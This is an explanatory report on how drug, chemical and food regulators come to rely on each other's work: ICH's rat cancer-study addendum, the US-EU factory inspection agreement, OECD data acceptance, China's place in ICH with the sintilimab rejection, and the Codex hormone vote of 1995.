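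Regulators from Europe, Japan and the United States reviewed the dossiers separately, without knowing the company or the compound. Canada and Switzerland joined later. When a rat study ended, the regulators judged its results without looking at the prediction, then compared the two.

Twenty-five companies submitted 49 dossiers. One contained interim results, and three companies could not supply the final rat data, which left 45 cases.

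| Category | Companies' choice | Regulators' choice | Regulators unanimous | Rat tumours: yes / unclear / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Very likely to cause cancer in people | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 / 0 / 1 |
| 2. Uncertain, rat study needed | 11 | 18 | 15 | 6 / 3 / 9 |
| 3a. Tumours likely in rats but not in people | 14 | 12 | 7 | 4 / 3 / 5 |
| 3b. Tumours unlikely in rats or people | 17 | 12 | 5 | 1 / 2 / 9 |

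Companies put 31 of the 45 drugs into categories 3a and 3b, where the risk to people is low and the rat study adds nothing. The table counts regulators as agreeing if at least one did, which happened for 24 of the 31 drugs, but all the regulators agreed for only 12. For the other 7, every regulator wanted the rat study, which then showed clear or possible tumours for 3 of them. Across all 45 drugs, the regulators were unanimous 28 times. When they are split, a company that wants to sell everywhere must still run the study if even one agency insists on it.

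Companies and regulators also read finished studies differently. The regulators called eight results unclear, and the companies had reported seven of those as negative.

The most serious error concerned a heart drug that the company and all the regulators had agreed was unlikely to cause tumours in rats or people. The rats then developed uterine cancer at about twice the exposure the company expected in patients. The six-month study had shown heavier uteruses in treated rats, but nobody had recognized this as a warning. Bourcier and colleagues now advise treating such a change as a possible sign of cancer risk. The heart drug was the one error among the 12 drugs for which everyone thought the rat study unnecessary. With so few cases, the true error rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to almost 40%.

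Predictions of which tumours would appear were often wrong. For one insomnia drug, the company expected tumours of the liver and of one type of thyroid cell, but the rats developed leukaemia and tumours of another type of thyroid cell. These appeared at more than 60 times the human exposure, so the regulators still saw little risk to people. A schizophrenia drug seemed likely to cause breast tumours in rats by raising the hormone prolactin. Some regulators accepted the usual view that this has little relevance to people, while others pointed to data from patients suggesting that it might be relevant. The trial run could not show who was right, because it compared predictions with results in rats and with the regulators' own judgement about risk, not with cancer in people.

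Bourcier and colleagues estimate that companies could have avoided about 27% of the rat studies (the 12 unanimous cases out of 45). That is probably too high for drugs in general, because companies chose which drugs to submit and ICH had particularly wanted cases where the study looked unnecessary. But companies had little chance to answer regulators' doubts during the trial run, and in normal practice their answers could turn some split decisions into agreement.

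ICH adopted the change in August 2022 as an addendum to its cancer guideline. A company may now argue from the weight of evidence, using the same kinds of facts as in the dossiers, that a rat study would add nothing. It must still run either the short or the long mouse study. European regulators objected that if the rat study is unnecessary, the less informative mouse study must be too. The disagreement of the 1990s has therefore continued through two rounds of harmonization. Companies were quick to use the new argument. In 2021 and 2022 the European Medicines Agency received more than 40 requests about whether animal cancer studies were needed, and it rejected those that left out parts of the evidence.

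Abraham and Reed's criticism fits the 1997 change much better than the addendum. In 1997, ICH adopted the new tests first and companies checked them afterwards. For the addendum, regulators ran a blinded trial for seven years before they changed the rule. The trial was small and its sample was skewed, but it could have shown that the idea was wrong. In several cases, it showed that the companies were too optimistic.

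### Pooling company data to settle the dispute

In both S1 and S4, regulators made progress by reviewing the same past studies together. Companies owned most of this evidence and did not want competitors to see it. PhRMA's members therefore hid the identities of their compounds, and the FDA passed the anonymised data to the European and Japanese agencies. European regulators reanalysed the data and found that a drug's intended action on the body helped to predict tumours, which the industry proposal had largely ignored. The drug's biological target became the first factor in the addendum.

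During the trial run, regulators discussed individual drugs without the industry members of the working group and showed those members only anonymized results. Even the agencies needed confidentiality agreements with each other, and Canada could not join until it had one. Details of two of the 45 drugs remain secret.

Pooling helped regulators agree because they made decisions about particular drugs instead of arguing about whether rat studies are useful in general. Regulators who disagreed had to say why, and the reason was often fairly narrow, such as a missing description of how the body breaks the drug down. A company can fill many of those gaps.

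The drawback was that regulators depended on companies for their evidence. Between 2013 and 2017, the FDA received cancer studies for 145 compounds, roughly three times the number of dossiers in the trial run. Nobody knows whether results for the drugs left out would have been harder to predict. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis without the full data. Regulators could reduce the problem by using every application in their archives, including those that companies would not have volunteered, and the FDA did add some data of its own to the industry's pool. But companies designed and ran most of those studies too. Government laboratories had often helped to validate the older rodent tests, which gave regulators a source of evidence that industry did not control.

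Mistakes made under the addendum will also be harder to find. Regulators could score the predictions only because companies ran all 45 rat studies anyway. Now, when everyone agrees that a study is unnecessary, nobody runs it, and a second case like the heart drug could pass unnoticed. Bourcier and colleagues recommend tracking how often the agencies agree with each other under the new rule, but agencies can agree and still be wrong, as they were about the heart drug.

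## How the United States and the European Union came to accept each other's factory inspections

A drug that has passed every test in ICH's guidelines can still harm patients if the factory makes it badly. Regulators therefore inspect factories for good manufacturing practice (GMP), which includes standards for equipment, record-keeping and checks on each batch. American and European inspectors were visiting many of the same plants and looking for much the same faults. In 1998 the United States and the European Union agreed to recognize each other's inspections, but they did not fully do so for ordinary human medicines until 2019.

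### The agreement of 1998

The Agreement on Mutual Recognition took effect on 1 December 1998, with six annexes on goods ranging from telecommunications equipment to recreational boats. The annex on medicines gave the regulators three years to assess each other. After that, each side would "normally endorse" inspection reports from any authority it had found equivalent.

The *EC-U.S. MRA Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices* allowed the American and European regulatory systems to count as equivalent without having identical procedures. They only had to be "sufficiently comparable" for an inspection report to show whether a factory had met the relevant rules. The two sides also disagreed on the definition of good manufacturing practices, and in June 1999 they settled that dispute by keeping both definitions in the text, one labelled American and the other European.

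The FDA had good reason to want the agreement, because relying on European reports would let it send its own inspectors elsewhere. Holston (1998), in *Testimony on the Agreement on Mutual Recognition*, told Congress on the agency's behalf that it had more than doubled its yearly foreign inspections during the 1990s, to 390 in 1997, but still could not visit foreign firms often enough.

The European Commission wanted much more. Its long-term goal was for products approved under European rules to enter other markets without further scrutiny. Its trade department had taken over the talks from the officials responsible for medicines. According to Holston, the trade negotiators sometimes assumed that trade came first, and the Americans told them that health and safety came before trade. The FDA also secured a veto, because a joint committee with one vote for each side would have to agree unanimously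 on which authorities were equivalent.

Consumer groups on both sides of the Atlantic were suspicious. The Trans Atlantic Consumer Dialogue's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) warned that weaker oversight would help companies evade the rules, and that tying two regulatory systems together would make both harder to improve. The first warning applied better to the annex on medical devices, which gave some of the regulators' work to private bodies, than to the medicines annex, which left inspections with governments.

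### Why the annex stalled

Each EU country inspects its own factories, so the FDA had to assess 15 national inspectorates while the Europeans had to assess only the FDA. The annex listed about 30 criteria, such as the legal power to enter factories, training, safeguards against conflicts of interest and the ability to take bad drugs off the market.

*Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the FDA had no comprehensive plan for assessing European inspection systems nearly three months into the transition. The FDA's own timetable had called for a plan by July 1998, but staff did not start on it until January 1999. In August GAO reported that the FDA had a plan but had not worked out how to apply the criteria. FDA officials could not yet say which features of the American system a European country had to match, and expected the assessment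 teams to decide as they went along.

The FDA estimated that it would need about $10 million, including 125 staff-years, by the end of the first year of operation. It also planned to withhold its final judgement on every country until the three years were over, to treat them all alike. This was fair, but it meant that even if a country passed early, no inspections could be dropped until then.

The job grew in 2004, when ten countries, most of them formerly communist, joined the EU and raised the number of inspectorates to 25. Pharmaceutical Technology's *EU–US Mutual Recognition Agreement on GMP Inspections* (2017) describes the competence of all the national authorities as the FDA's greatest concern, which became critical after the enlargement.

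Confidentiality was the other main obstacle. An inspection report can reveal how a company makes its product, so the FDA removed trade secrets from the reports it gave to European regulators, which often made the reports hard to use. This was a bigger problem than it would have been in most agreements of this kind, because the FDA does not issue certificates stating that a factory complies, and European officials therefore needed the reports themselves. The National Academies' *Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World* (2020) compares the agreement with ten others and finds that those ten rely mainly on such certificates.

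The FDA also had fairly little to lose from delay. American law required it to inspect domestic drug factories every two years but set no such schedule for foreign ones, so it could legally leave a low-risk European plant uninspected. The agreement, by contrast, required years of work before it saved the FDA any trips. GAO's findings are equally consistent with the agency stalling on purpose and with officials underestimating the work and having other things to do.

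### Contaminated heparin and a new law

In January 2008 the FDA learned that dialysis patients were having severe allergic reactions to heparin, a blood thinner made from pig intestines. More than half of the world's finished heparin depended on Chinese materials, which came from thousands of small farms and passed through workshops and middlemen before reaching a drug factory. Somebody in this supply chain had apparently added a substitute to save money. Pew's *Why is the Heparin Case Study Important?* (2012) reports that the substitute cost nearly 100 times less to make and that standard tests did not detect it.

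The number of deaths caused by contaminated heparin is uncertain. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010) examined 94 reports of deaths among patients given heparin. The FDA had analysed all of the reports but could not establish whether contamination had caused any of the deaths, because the data were poor and the patients' illnesses might have killed them.

The FDA had not inspected any Chinese heparin firm in the 20 months before the crisis. According to Pharmaceutical Technology's *FDA Inspection Program Under Scrutiny*, in 2004 it should have inspected the Changzhou plant that supplied Baxter, one of the two main American sellers, but it misidentified the site. PBS (2008) reported that the FDA later accused the plant of using unclean tanks and accepting materials from unacceptable suppliers. Two other Chinese firms refused to give FDA inspectors full access. The agency never found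 the original source of the contamination.

Accepting European inspections could have helped only indirectly, by freeing FDA inspectors to go to China, where the problem was. BioPharm International's *FDA Moves Forward on Mutual GMP Inspections with Europe* reports more than 1,000 registered drug plants in Europe, and every visit the FDA could skip there left more time for factories in China and India.

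The crisis also showed the value of information from other regulators. By March 2008, at least ten countries had found the contaminant in their heparin. The FDA learned from them that one of the Chinese manufacturers involved was also the main supplier to APP, which was taking over almost the whole American market after Baxter's recall. The FDA investigated and concluded that APP's American heparin was clean.

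European officials argued that the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act, which Congress passed in 2012, allowed the FDA to share trade secrets with other regulators. But in April 2017 the agency was still redacting them from its reports. Before sharing them, it had to certify that every EU country had the legal authority and the practical ability to protect them. The two sides then agreed on what the National Academies call a "super confidentiality commitment", designed to keep redactions to a minimum.

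It is hard to know how much the heparin case contributed to the new agreement. The FDA began observing European audits only six years later, when the two sides were also negotiating a broad trade pact, the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership. Still, it was much easier to argue for shifting inspectors to Asia after 2008. The trade talks later deadlocked, but the agreement on inspections survived.

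### Recognition country by country

European inspectorates already audited one another, and FDA experts began observing these audits in 2014. BioPharm International's *EU and US Pledge to Recognize Each Other’s GMP Inspections* gives the example of Norway and the United Kingdom auditing Sweden's inspectorate. By March 2017 the FDA had observed 14 audits. Observing them was probably easier than the 1999 plan, under which FDA teams would have run their own document reviews and visits in each country. The FDA also checked every authority's rules on conflicts of interest.

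The two sides amended the annex in early 2017. USTR's *United States–European Union Amended Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices* calls the European review an "equivalence assessment" and the American one a "capability assessment". The FDA assessed whether an inspectorate could carry out inspections that met American requirements.

Under the new deadlines, the FDA had to approve eight countries by November 2017 for the agreement to start, and the remaining 20 by 15 July 2019 or the agreement would end. FDA (2017) announced the first eight: Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, then an EU member. EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) lists the later dates.

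| Period | Countries the FDA approved | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | 8 | 8 |
| March to June 2018 | 6 | 14 |
| September to November 2018 | 6 | 20 |
| February to April 2019 | 4 | 24 |
| June to July 2019 | 4 | 28 |

Slovakia was the last EU country the FDA approved, on 11 July 2019, four days before the deadline. Approving countries one at a time probably helped, because each approval could reduce inspections straight away. By 2019 the FDA also had something to lose if the agreement lapsed.

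The savings so far look useful but modest. Abdoo (2019), in *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex*, reports that in the annex's first two years the FDA put off 157 inspections in the EU after reading European reports, though it may still carry out some of them later. European inspectors carried out 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA carried out 14 at theirs. Abdoo, an FDA official, doesn't estimate the money saved and acknowledges that regulators need more data. A National Academies committee found a surprising lack of evidence about how well such agreements work anywhere.

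Since 11 July 2019, European importers have not had to retest batches of human medicines made in the United States if the manufacturer has already tested them there and supplies a certificate with each batch.

### What the agreement covers now

The agreement covers most human medicines on the market, including many biological products, and their active ingredients. It began to cover veterinary medicines on 30 May 2023, when the FDA approved the authorities of 16 EU countries. The FDA did not finish assessing the rest until 29 May 2026, partly because some countries have separate inspectorates for animal drugs.

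The agreement does not yet cover human vaccines or medicines derived from plasma. In 2017 the two sides expected to settle by July 2022 which products it would cover, but in June 2026 the European Medicines Agency still described a decision on these two groups as a later step. For now, the agreement also leaves out experimental medicines and advanced therapies, such as gene therapies, and it excludes human blood, tissues and organs altogether.

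Since October 2025, EU authorities have also been able to rely on FDA inspections in other countries. This may matter more than the original agreement, because many factories are now outside the US and the EU. EU authorities decide case by case, and may postpone a visit they would normally make before approving a drug. Both sides can still inspect any factory in the other's territory. They share findings about factories, but each decides for itself what to do about a bad report.

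### How chemical regulators accept each other's tests

The OECD's system for chemicals, Mutual Acceptance of Data, dates from 1981. Its *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021) explains that a government must accept another country's safety study if the laboratory followed the OECD's Test Guidelines and its principles of Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). The GLP principles cover how a laboratory is organized and managed, and how it performs and reports studies, so that regulators abroad have grounds to trust the results.

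Governments monitor whether laboratories in their own countries comply with good laboratory practice (GLP). In 1989 the OECD countries agreed on a framework for recognizing each other's monitoring. OECD's *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring* describes on-site evaluations of each national programme. A country does not have to accept data from another country whose programme has not passed its evaluation, according to OECD's *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes*.

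Sharing the evaluations saves work. The 45 countries in the system would need 1,980 assessments if each one assessed the other 44 separately, but they need only 45 if each country is assessed once and the others accept the result.

The estimate that the OECD's chemicals work saves €309 million a year comes from 2018 surveys of governments and companies. Based on the companies' answers, the OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) assumes that if each region had slightly different test methods, companies would have to repeat 30% of tests for industrial chemicals and 35% for pesticides and biocides (products such as disinfectants).

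Pesticides account for about two-thirds of the savings. Companies introduce 11 new ones a year, testing each costs about €21.5 million, and each goes on sale in an average of 3.5 regions. Without the system, companies would therefore repeat 35% of the tests in 2.5 further regions:

11 × €21.5 million × 0.35 × 2.5 = €206.9 million

Similar sums for other products bring the total to about €318 million. Subtracting €8 million for staff, travel and meetings leaves €309 million. The OECD also estimates that the system and its computer methods for predicting toxicity spare about 32,700 animals a year in tests of new industrial chemicals alone.

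The result depends heavily on the share of tests that companies would have to repeat, which nobody can observe. The saving on pesticides would fall to €118 million if that share were 20%. The OECD considers its figures conservative, since governments would be unlikely to accept so much data from unfamiliar methods. But it also assumes that companies would still sell in every region, though some would presumably skip a small market rather than pay for more tests. The total excludes medicines because drug companies gave inconsistent answers. Its order of magnitude seems plausible, but its third digit is not reliable.

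### From a shared method to an accepted result

Both cases suggest that a shared method is only the first of several things regulators need before they will rely on each other's results.

| What regulators need | Chemical tests | Drug factory inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Shared method | OECD Test Guidelines | Comparable manufacturing rules |
| Quality rules | Good Laboratory Practice | Standards for inspectors' training, independence and reports |
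| Checks by peers | Evaluations of national laboratory monitoring | Audits of 28 inspectorates |
| Legal power to share data | Less important, because companies submit their own studies | US law of 2012 and confidentiality commitments |
| Acceptance | Required for data from countries that pass evaluation | Country by country, 2017 to 2019 |

Each step makes the next one easier. Once regulators share a method, quality rules give them reason to think that a laboratory or inspectorate applied it properly, and peer checks show whether that body follows the rules in practice. Legal power to share data matters most when the evidence belongs to someone else, as when a foreign institute wants to test a company's AI model.

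Governments sometimes promise to accept each other's work before the checks are in place. The OECD countries promised to accept each other's data eight years before they agreed on how to recognize each other's monitoring, and the United States and the EU signed their agreement 16 years before the observed audits began. An early promise can give officials a reason to do the remaining work, but American and European officials needed a second agreement, with a deadline and a penalty, to finish it. The checks also have to continue afterwards, and the amended annex requires a new audit of each EU inspectorate every five or six years.

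## China's entry into drug harmonization and the limits of trust in its data

American and European regulators took two decades to start relying on each other's factory inspections, even though they were allies, and China is a harder case. Its drug regulator joined ICH in June 2017, after ICH's 2015 reform opened membership to more countries, and has since adopted ICH's guidelines in full. American regulators still hesitate to approve a drug based on Chinese trials alone, and some members of Congress want China out of ICH.

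### Why new drugs reached China late

Before the reforms, a foreign company had to run a separate trial in Chinese patients before it could apply to sell a new drug in China. In 2012, regulators took 14 months to review a request to run such a trial, according to DIA Global Forum's *Around the Globe*. After the trial, the company's application for approval waited an average of 12.3 months for review to begin, according to Zhu and Zhang (2025) in *Regulatory efforts to address the access gap for foreign new drugs*. Many companies put off applying. *Bridging the new drug access gap between China and the United States* cites an estimate that new drugs reached China a median of 3.7 years after the United States or the EU.

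The government began to overhaul the system in 2015 and told companies to check their own trial data. In 2016 the Chinese regulator reported on more than 1,600 drug applications and concluded that companies should withdraw 80% of them because the data were fraudulent or substandard. Foreign regulators have cited this figure against Chinese data ever since, although the Chinese regulator itself looked for the problem and published what it found.

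In February 2016 China also introduced priority review for valuable new drugs. In October 2017 it announced that it would accept foreign trial data, and it issued technical rules in July 2018, as the lawyers Gu, Zheng and colleagues recount. By 2023 the median review time for a request to start a trial was 30 working days.

China joined ICH during this period. It had put 46 ICH guidelines into effect by 2021, according to *Regulatory Convergence in Cell and Gene Therapy*, and DIA Global Forum reports that it later reached all 71. It has continued to adopt new ones, including a January 2026 guideline on safety studies that use data from routine care (Cisema, *China NMPA Applies ICH M14 to Non-Interventional Safety Studies using Real-World Evidence*, 2026).

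A country can adopt an international guideline and still add its own requirements. *Advancing Wider Implementation of Multi-regional Clinical Trials in East Asia* reports that China still requires a bridging study in local patients for drugs already proved safe and effective abroad. China makes many exceptions, mostly for rare diseases and urgently needed drugs.

### How much the delay fell

*Regulatory reforms and the impact on overseas new drug accessibility in China* (Tang and Yang, 2026) compares the foreign drugs that China approved in 2010–2017 with those it approved in 2018–2025. The number of drugs rose from 82 to 279. For the 316 drugs that the FDA had also approved, the median delay behind the United States fell by about eight months, from 1,442 days to 1,188, which is a fairly small improvement for such a large reform.

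The median delay probably understates the change. When China dropped its requirement for local trials, companies brought in drugs they had sold elsewhere for years, and each of these counts as a very long delay. Drugs that never reached China aren't counted in either period.

Tang and Yang also sorted the later drugs by the evidence that companies used to win approval:

| Evidence used in China | Drugs approved, 2018–2025 | Median delay behind the US |
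|---|---|---|
| Multinational trial that included China | 103 | 737.5 days |
| Foreign data alone | 94 | 1,069 days |
| Foreign data and a bridging study | 23 | 1,289.5 days |
| Additional trials in China | 59 | 2,066 days |

Drugs from multinational trials reached China more than three and a half years sooner than drugs that needed extra Chinese trials. Some of that gap reflects planning, since companies that include Chinese patients from the start presumably want to sell there early. But the order of the four groups fits the idea that repeated trials cause delay.

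None of this isolates the effect of joining ICH. *Harmonizing health* found that, of the countries it compares, China had the largest fall in the time companies waited before applying there, but it warns that a regulator that joins ICH is usually improving in other ways too. Zhu and Zhang studied one such improvement, priority review, using 410 approvals of imported drugs from 2007 to 2023. They estimated that it cut the delay by 1,157 days, with about 90% of the reduction coming from companies applying sooner and the rest from faster review.

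Zhu and Zhang's estimate is very uncertain, with a margin of error that runs from about one month to more than six years. No drug had priority review before the programme existed, so they had to pick out older drugs that resembled the later priority ones, and they found only 66 usable matches across the two comparison groups. The estimate still suggests that China got much of its faster access from reforms it could have made without joining an international body.

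### What each side gained

China gained standing in ICH as well as access to drugs. ICH's members re-elected China's regulator to the management committee in 2021 and 2024, which gives China a say in which guidelines ICH writes.

Chinese companies gained a route into foreign markets. In *Maintaining America's Leadership in Biomedical Innovation*, Bollyky (2026) of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Congress that China's share of clinical trials started worldwide rose from 1% in 2009 to about 30% in 2024. Bollyky credits ICH standards, quicker permission for trials and a dense network of research contractors. The 30% includes trials run only in China, so it is weak evidence of China's part in multinational ones. An FDA analysis found that China's part in multinational cancer trials was still small in 2022 compared with that of other Asian countries.

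The existing members gained easier access to the world's second-largest national drug market. Companies can send China an application in the same format they use elsewhere, and they can often avoid a separate Chinese trial. They can also run early trials there three to five times faster than in the United States, at a third to half the cost. American politicians have come to see these faster, cheaper trials as a threat.

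### The sintilimab decision

Sintilimab is an antibody that helps the immune system attack tumours. Innovent, a company in Suzhou, developed it with the American firm Eli Lilly. Innovent tested it against a common form of lung cancer in the ORIENT-11 trial, which ran at 48 hospitals, all in China. Patients received chemotherapy with either sintilimab or a placebo. Those given sintilimab died or had their cancer grow at about half the rate of those given the placebo, and the median time before either happened was 3.9 months longer.

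The companies applied for American approval in March 2021. In February 2022 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether it should require more trials, in patients and conditions relevant to the United States, before making a final decision. They voted yes by 14 to 1, although FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2022) record that the committee found the evidence of safety and efficacy convincing. The FDA rejected the application the next month, as Healio's *FDA rejects sintilimab with chemotherapy for non-small cell lung cancer* (2022) reports.

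The best scientific objection was that ORIENT-11 tested sintilimab against chemotherapy alone. When the trial began in 2018, American patients could already get pembrolizumab, a similar antibody, alongside chemotherapy. In pembrolizumab's own trial, patients on that combination lived a median of 22 months, compared with 10.6 on chemotherapy alone. American doctors would not have enrolled patients in a trial that might give them only chemotherapy. They needed to know whether sintilimab was as good as pembrolizumab, which ORIENT-11 did not test.

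Innovent designed the trial for approval in China, where the pembrolizumab combination was not yet available. China approved that combination about seven months after the first patient enrolled, but Innovent did not update the consent form to tell patients, and later conceded that it should have. The company first spoke to the FDA about the trial in April 2020, after the main result was known.

The objection to the endpoint was also reasonable, though less decisive. ORIENT-11 measured how long patients went before their cancer grew or they died, and did not formally test whether they lived longer. The FDA preferred overall survival, which other drugs of this type had already improved. In 2017 it had given the pembrolizumab combination an early approval on the same kind of endpoint as ORIENT-11's, but patients had fewer alternatives then.

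Both objections would have applied to a trial run entirely in France. The argument about the patient population was more specific to China, and weaker. In the FDA (2022) transcript, the agency's reviewers pointed out that the patients were all Chinese, 76% of them men, with a median age of 61. American patients are older, and about half are women. But the pembrolizumab trial that the reviewers used as the standard had enrolled only 2.3% Black and 2.9% Asian patients, which they admitted was "not optimal".

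There was some direct evidence on whether the drug would work differently in Americans. Innovent compared how the body handled sintilimab in 475 Chinese and 39 American patients and found no important difference between Chinese and white patients. Only five of the Americans were Black, too few to draw conclusions about Black patients. An FDA analysis of similar drugs had found that Asian and non-Asian patients got about the same benefit over chemotherapy. The reviewers replied that Asian patients in that analysis lived longer overall, but this is a difference in prognosis and doesn't show that the drug works less well in anyone else. The advisers doubted that American results would be very different, but they wanted proof, which is close to what China used to demand of foreign companies.

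The FDA's reviewers also had doubts about the data. FDA inspectors visited two of the trial's 48 hospitals and found that investigators at both had under-reported side effects and patients' other medicines. The reviewers also raised the 2016 scandal, though they did not know whether it involved any of the trial's hospitals. Innovent answered that the FDA had previously inspected ten of the trial's sites and that 48% of the sites had taken part in trials that led to American approvals. Nobody alleged that Innovent had fabricated the drug's benefit.

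In 2019 Richard Pazdur, the head of the FDA's cancer centre, made remarks that Innovent took as an invitation to submit Chinese data. Citeline's *Casualty Of Change* reports that by 2022 Pazdur said changes in treatment and in society had shifted the agency's thinking. The FDA knew of at least 25 applications, planned or under review, that relied mainly or wholly on Chinese trials, so approving Innovent's would have set a precedent. Innovent had also promised a cheaper drug, but the FDA cannot consider price.

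Innovent could cite ICH's 1998 guideline on bridging studies, but the FDA relied on a 2017 guideline that favors a single trial across several regions. The FDA argued that ICH had never meant the older guideline for "me-too drugs like sintilimab". Even that guideline requires a trial's comparator and endpoint to suit the country where the company is applying. China had adopted the same rules as the United States, but the FDA could still reject Innovent's application under them.

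The comparator alone would probably have led to the application's rejection, because American patients had many well-tested alternatives. The FDA asked for a multinational trial to show that patients on sintilimab live about as long as those on standard treatment, according to Formulary Watch. One adviser voted no, agreeing that multinational trials were ideal but objecting to making them a fixed condition of approval.

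### Obstacles to checking Chinese trials

A better-designed trial would have answered most of the scientific objections to sintilimab. Doubts about data are harder to settle, because someone has to visit the hospitals. Bollyky told Congress that only 20 of the FDA's 2,732 inspections of clinical research between 2016 and 2023 were in China, while 93% were in the United States. At that rate of 2.5 inspections a year in China, the FDA would need 19 years to visit every hospital in ORIENT-11.

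Some of the obstruction is political. IANS's *US House panel seeks curbs on Chinese drug-trial data* (2026) reports a US House committee's allegation that an investigator at a military hospital in Beijing blocked FDA inspectors in 2021 and again in 2024 by requiring them to recognize China's claims over Taiwan. The committee also says that Chinese officials impeded inspections in Xinjiang. These incidents cannot explain all of the low number of inspections, because the FDA does most of its inspecting in the United States and its two main review centres have lost 16–18% of their staff since late 2024.

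Chinese law adds another obstacle. A company needs approval from the National Health Commission to collect and study human genetic resources in a trial, according to ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers. The term covers samples such as blood and tissue, and the genetic information in them. China also regulates the export of specimens, and NIAID's *China Profile Updated* lists further guidance that the commission issued in 2025. A foreign laboratory could therefore need Chinese permission before repeating a genetic test on stored samples. Tang and Yang, who work at a Chinese university, want the government to simplify these procedures so that companies can include China earlier in multinational trials.

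The United States has also been adding restrictions. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 limits bulk transfers of Americans' health and genetic data to China, with exemptions for some clinical research. That June, the FDA said it would halt new trials that send Americans' cells to China for genetic engineering. Both governments have security reasons for keeping their citizens' data at home, but their combined rules make it harder to pool patient data or recheck a result.

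### Pressure to exclude China in 2026

Much of the American policy in 2026 is about competition with China. In June the US health department announced reforms to attract early trials back from overseas (Gardner, 2026, *HHS, responding to China's rise, moves to fast-track early drug research*). In October the government proposed a rule restricting American investment in Chinese biotech companies. The rule exempts licensing deals (Barrie, 2026, *US targets Chinese biotech investment, but licensing deals remain exempt*), so American firms could still buy the rights to Chinese drugs.

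The House committee went much further in November. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Select Committee Releases Prescription America* (2026) recommends restricting the FDA's use of Chinese trial data, banning data from military hospitals and Xinjiang, and pressing ICH to suspend China's membership. These recommendations are not law, and the FDA may still accept a foreign trial that meets good clinical practice, as long as it can inspect the site if it thinks it needs to.

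In August the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, had asked the FDA to restrict Chinese data unless the agency had inspected the site in the previous 12 months. At the 2016–2023 inspection rate, that would exclude nearly all Chinese data. A ban limited to hospitals that refuse inspectors is easier to justify, and companies have already moved toward one. According to the committee, AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb, Lilly, Merck and Pfizer have agreed not to start new trials at Chinese military hospitals.

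The committee's report combines doubts about the reliability of Chinese data with objections to China overtaking the United States in drug development, and the two need different remedies. More inspections could show whether the data are reliable, but they would not resolve the worry about competition, and reliable data might even make it worse. Suspending China from ICH would not give inspectors access to Chinese hospitals, and it would give China less reason to keep its trial rules in line with other countries' rules.

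## Food standards: split votes on growth drugs, agreement on testing modified crops

The founders of ICH chose their partners and left out countries with little to gain. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) set up in 1963, admits any country that belongs to either organization. According to the commission's *Who we are*, its members are 188 countries and the European Union. Another 246 organizations, including industry and consumer groups, attend as observers without a vote. The members include both countries whose ranchers give cattle growth hormones and countries that ban the meat.

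### How Codex writes a standard

At Codex, independent scientists on expert committees estimate the risk, and government delegates then decide on the standard. One committee, JECFA, covers food additives and veterinary drugs, and others cover pesticides and microbes.

FAO and WHO's *Codex Alimentarius Commission Procedural Manual* (2023) sets out eight steps for adopting a standard. The Commission approves the work (Step 1) and its secretariat arranges a first draft (Step 2). For drug residues, this draft consists of the limits that JECFA recommends. Governments and observers comment (Step 3), a specialist committee of delegates revises the text (Step 4), and the Commission adopts it as a draft (Step 5). Steps 6 and 7 repeat the comments and revision. At Step 8 the Commission adopts the final standard, sends it back, or holds it at that step. A standard should normally take no more than five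 years, but a text can stay at Step 8 for decades.

The Commission must make every effort to reach consensus and may vote on a standard only if that fails. Each country has one vote, and the EU can cast one for each of its member states present. A simple majority is enough to adopt a standard, but skipping Steps 6 and 7 requires a two-thirds majority.

### How the WTO raised the stakes

Before 1995, a government that disliked a standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission could ignore it. The Commission asked members to report which standards they had accepted, but few did. In 1991, its summary of acceptances was based on replies from about a dozen countries. According to its 1993 session report, only about 10% of members had reported accepting pesticide limits under the revised procedure.

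The WTO's food safety agreement (the SPS agreement) took effect on 1 January 1995. It names Codex as the source of international food safety standards, and national rules that conform to those standards are presumed legal. A stricter rule needs a scientific justification, and trading partners can challenge it before a WTO panel.

Codex standards remained voluntary, but they now affected who was likely to win a trade dispute. Suppose a country bans meat containing any trace of a drug. An exporter challenging the ban has a stronger case if Codex has adopted a limit for that drug, because it can cite a level that an international body has already accepted as safe. Without a Codex limit, the exporter has to argue from scratch that the ban lacks a scientific basis. The importing country therefore has good reason to oppose the limit while it is still a draft.

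According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's report on its July 1995 session, France reserved its position on some cereal standards because even their optional provisions might serve as a reference at the WTO. Members also complained that the session was too short, since so many texts now needed long debate. Thirteen years later, the secretariat asked the chairs of Codex committees what hindered consensus. One reply in the Commission's *Concept of "Consensus" and Its Application Within Codex* (2008) was that WTO recognition "sometimes leads to unmovable contradictory positions".

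### The hormone vote of 1995

Ranchers in North America and elsewhere implant hormones in cattle to make them grow faster on less feed. A European Community ban on the practice had been in force since 1988 and also applied to imported meat. The 1995 session had to decide on five of these hormones. Three of them (oestradiol, progesterone and testosterone) occur naturally in cattle and people, and JECFA had concluded that they needed no numerical limit when farmers used them properly. For the two synthetic hormones, zeranol and trenbolone, it recommended limits of 2 micrograms per kilogram of muscle and 10 per kilogram of liver.

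The EU wanted to wait for a scientific conference that the European Commission was organizing later that year, so Spain moved on the EU's behalf to postpone the debate. The motion failed by 31 votes to 28, with 5 abstentions. The United States then asked for a secret ballot, and the Codex Commission adopted the limits by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. The European Commission's observer called the secrecy regrettable and warned that Europe might rethink its part in Codex. Several EU governments publicly dissociated themselves from that warning.

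The European conference met at the end of 1995 and found no evidence that these hormones endangered consumers when farmers used them correctly. The EU kept its ban anyway, so its objection evidently didn't depend on the result of another scientific review.

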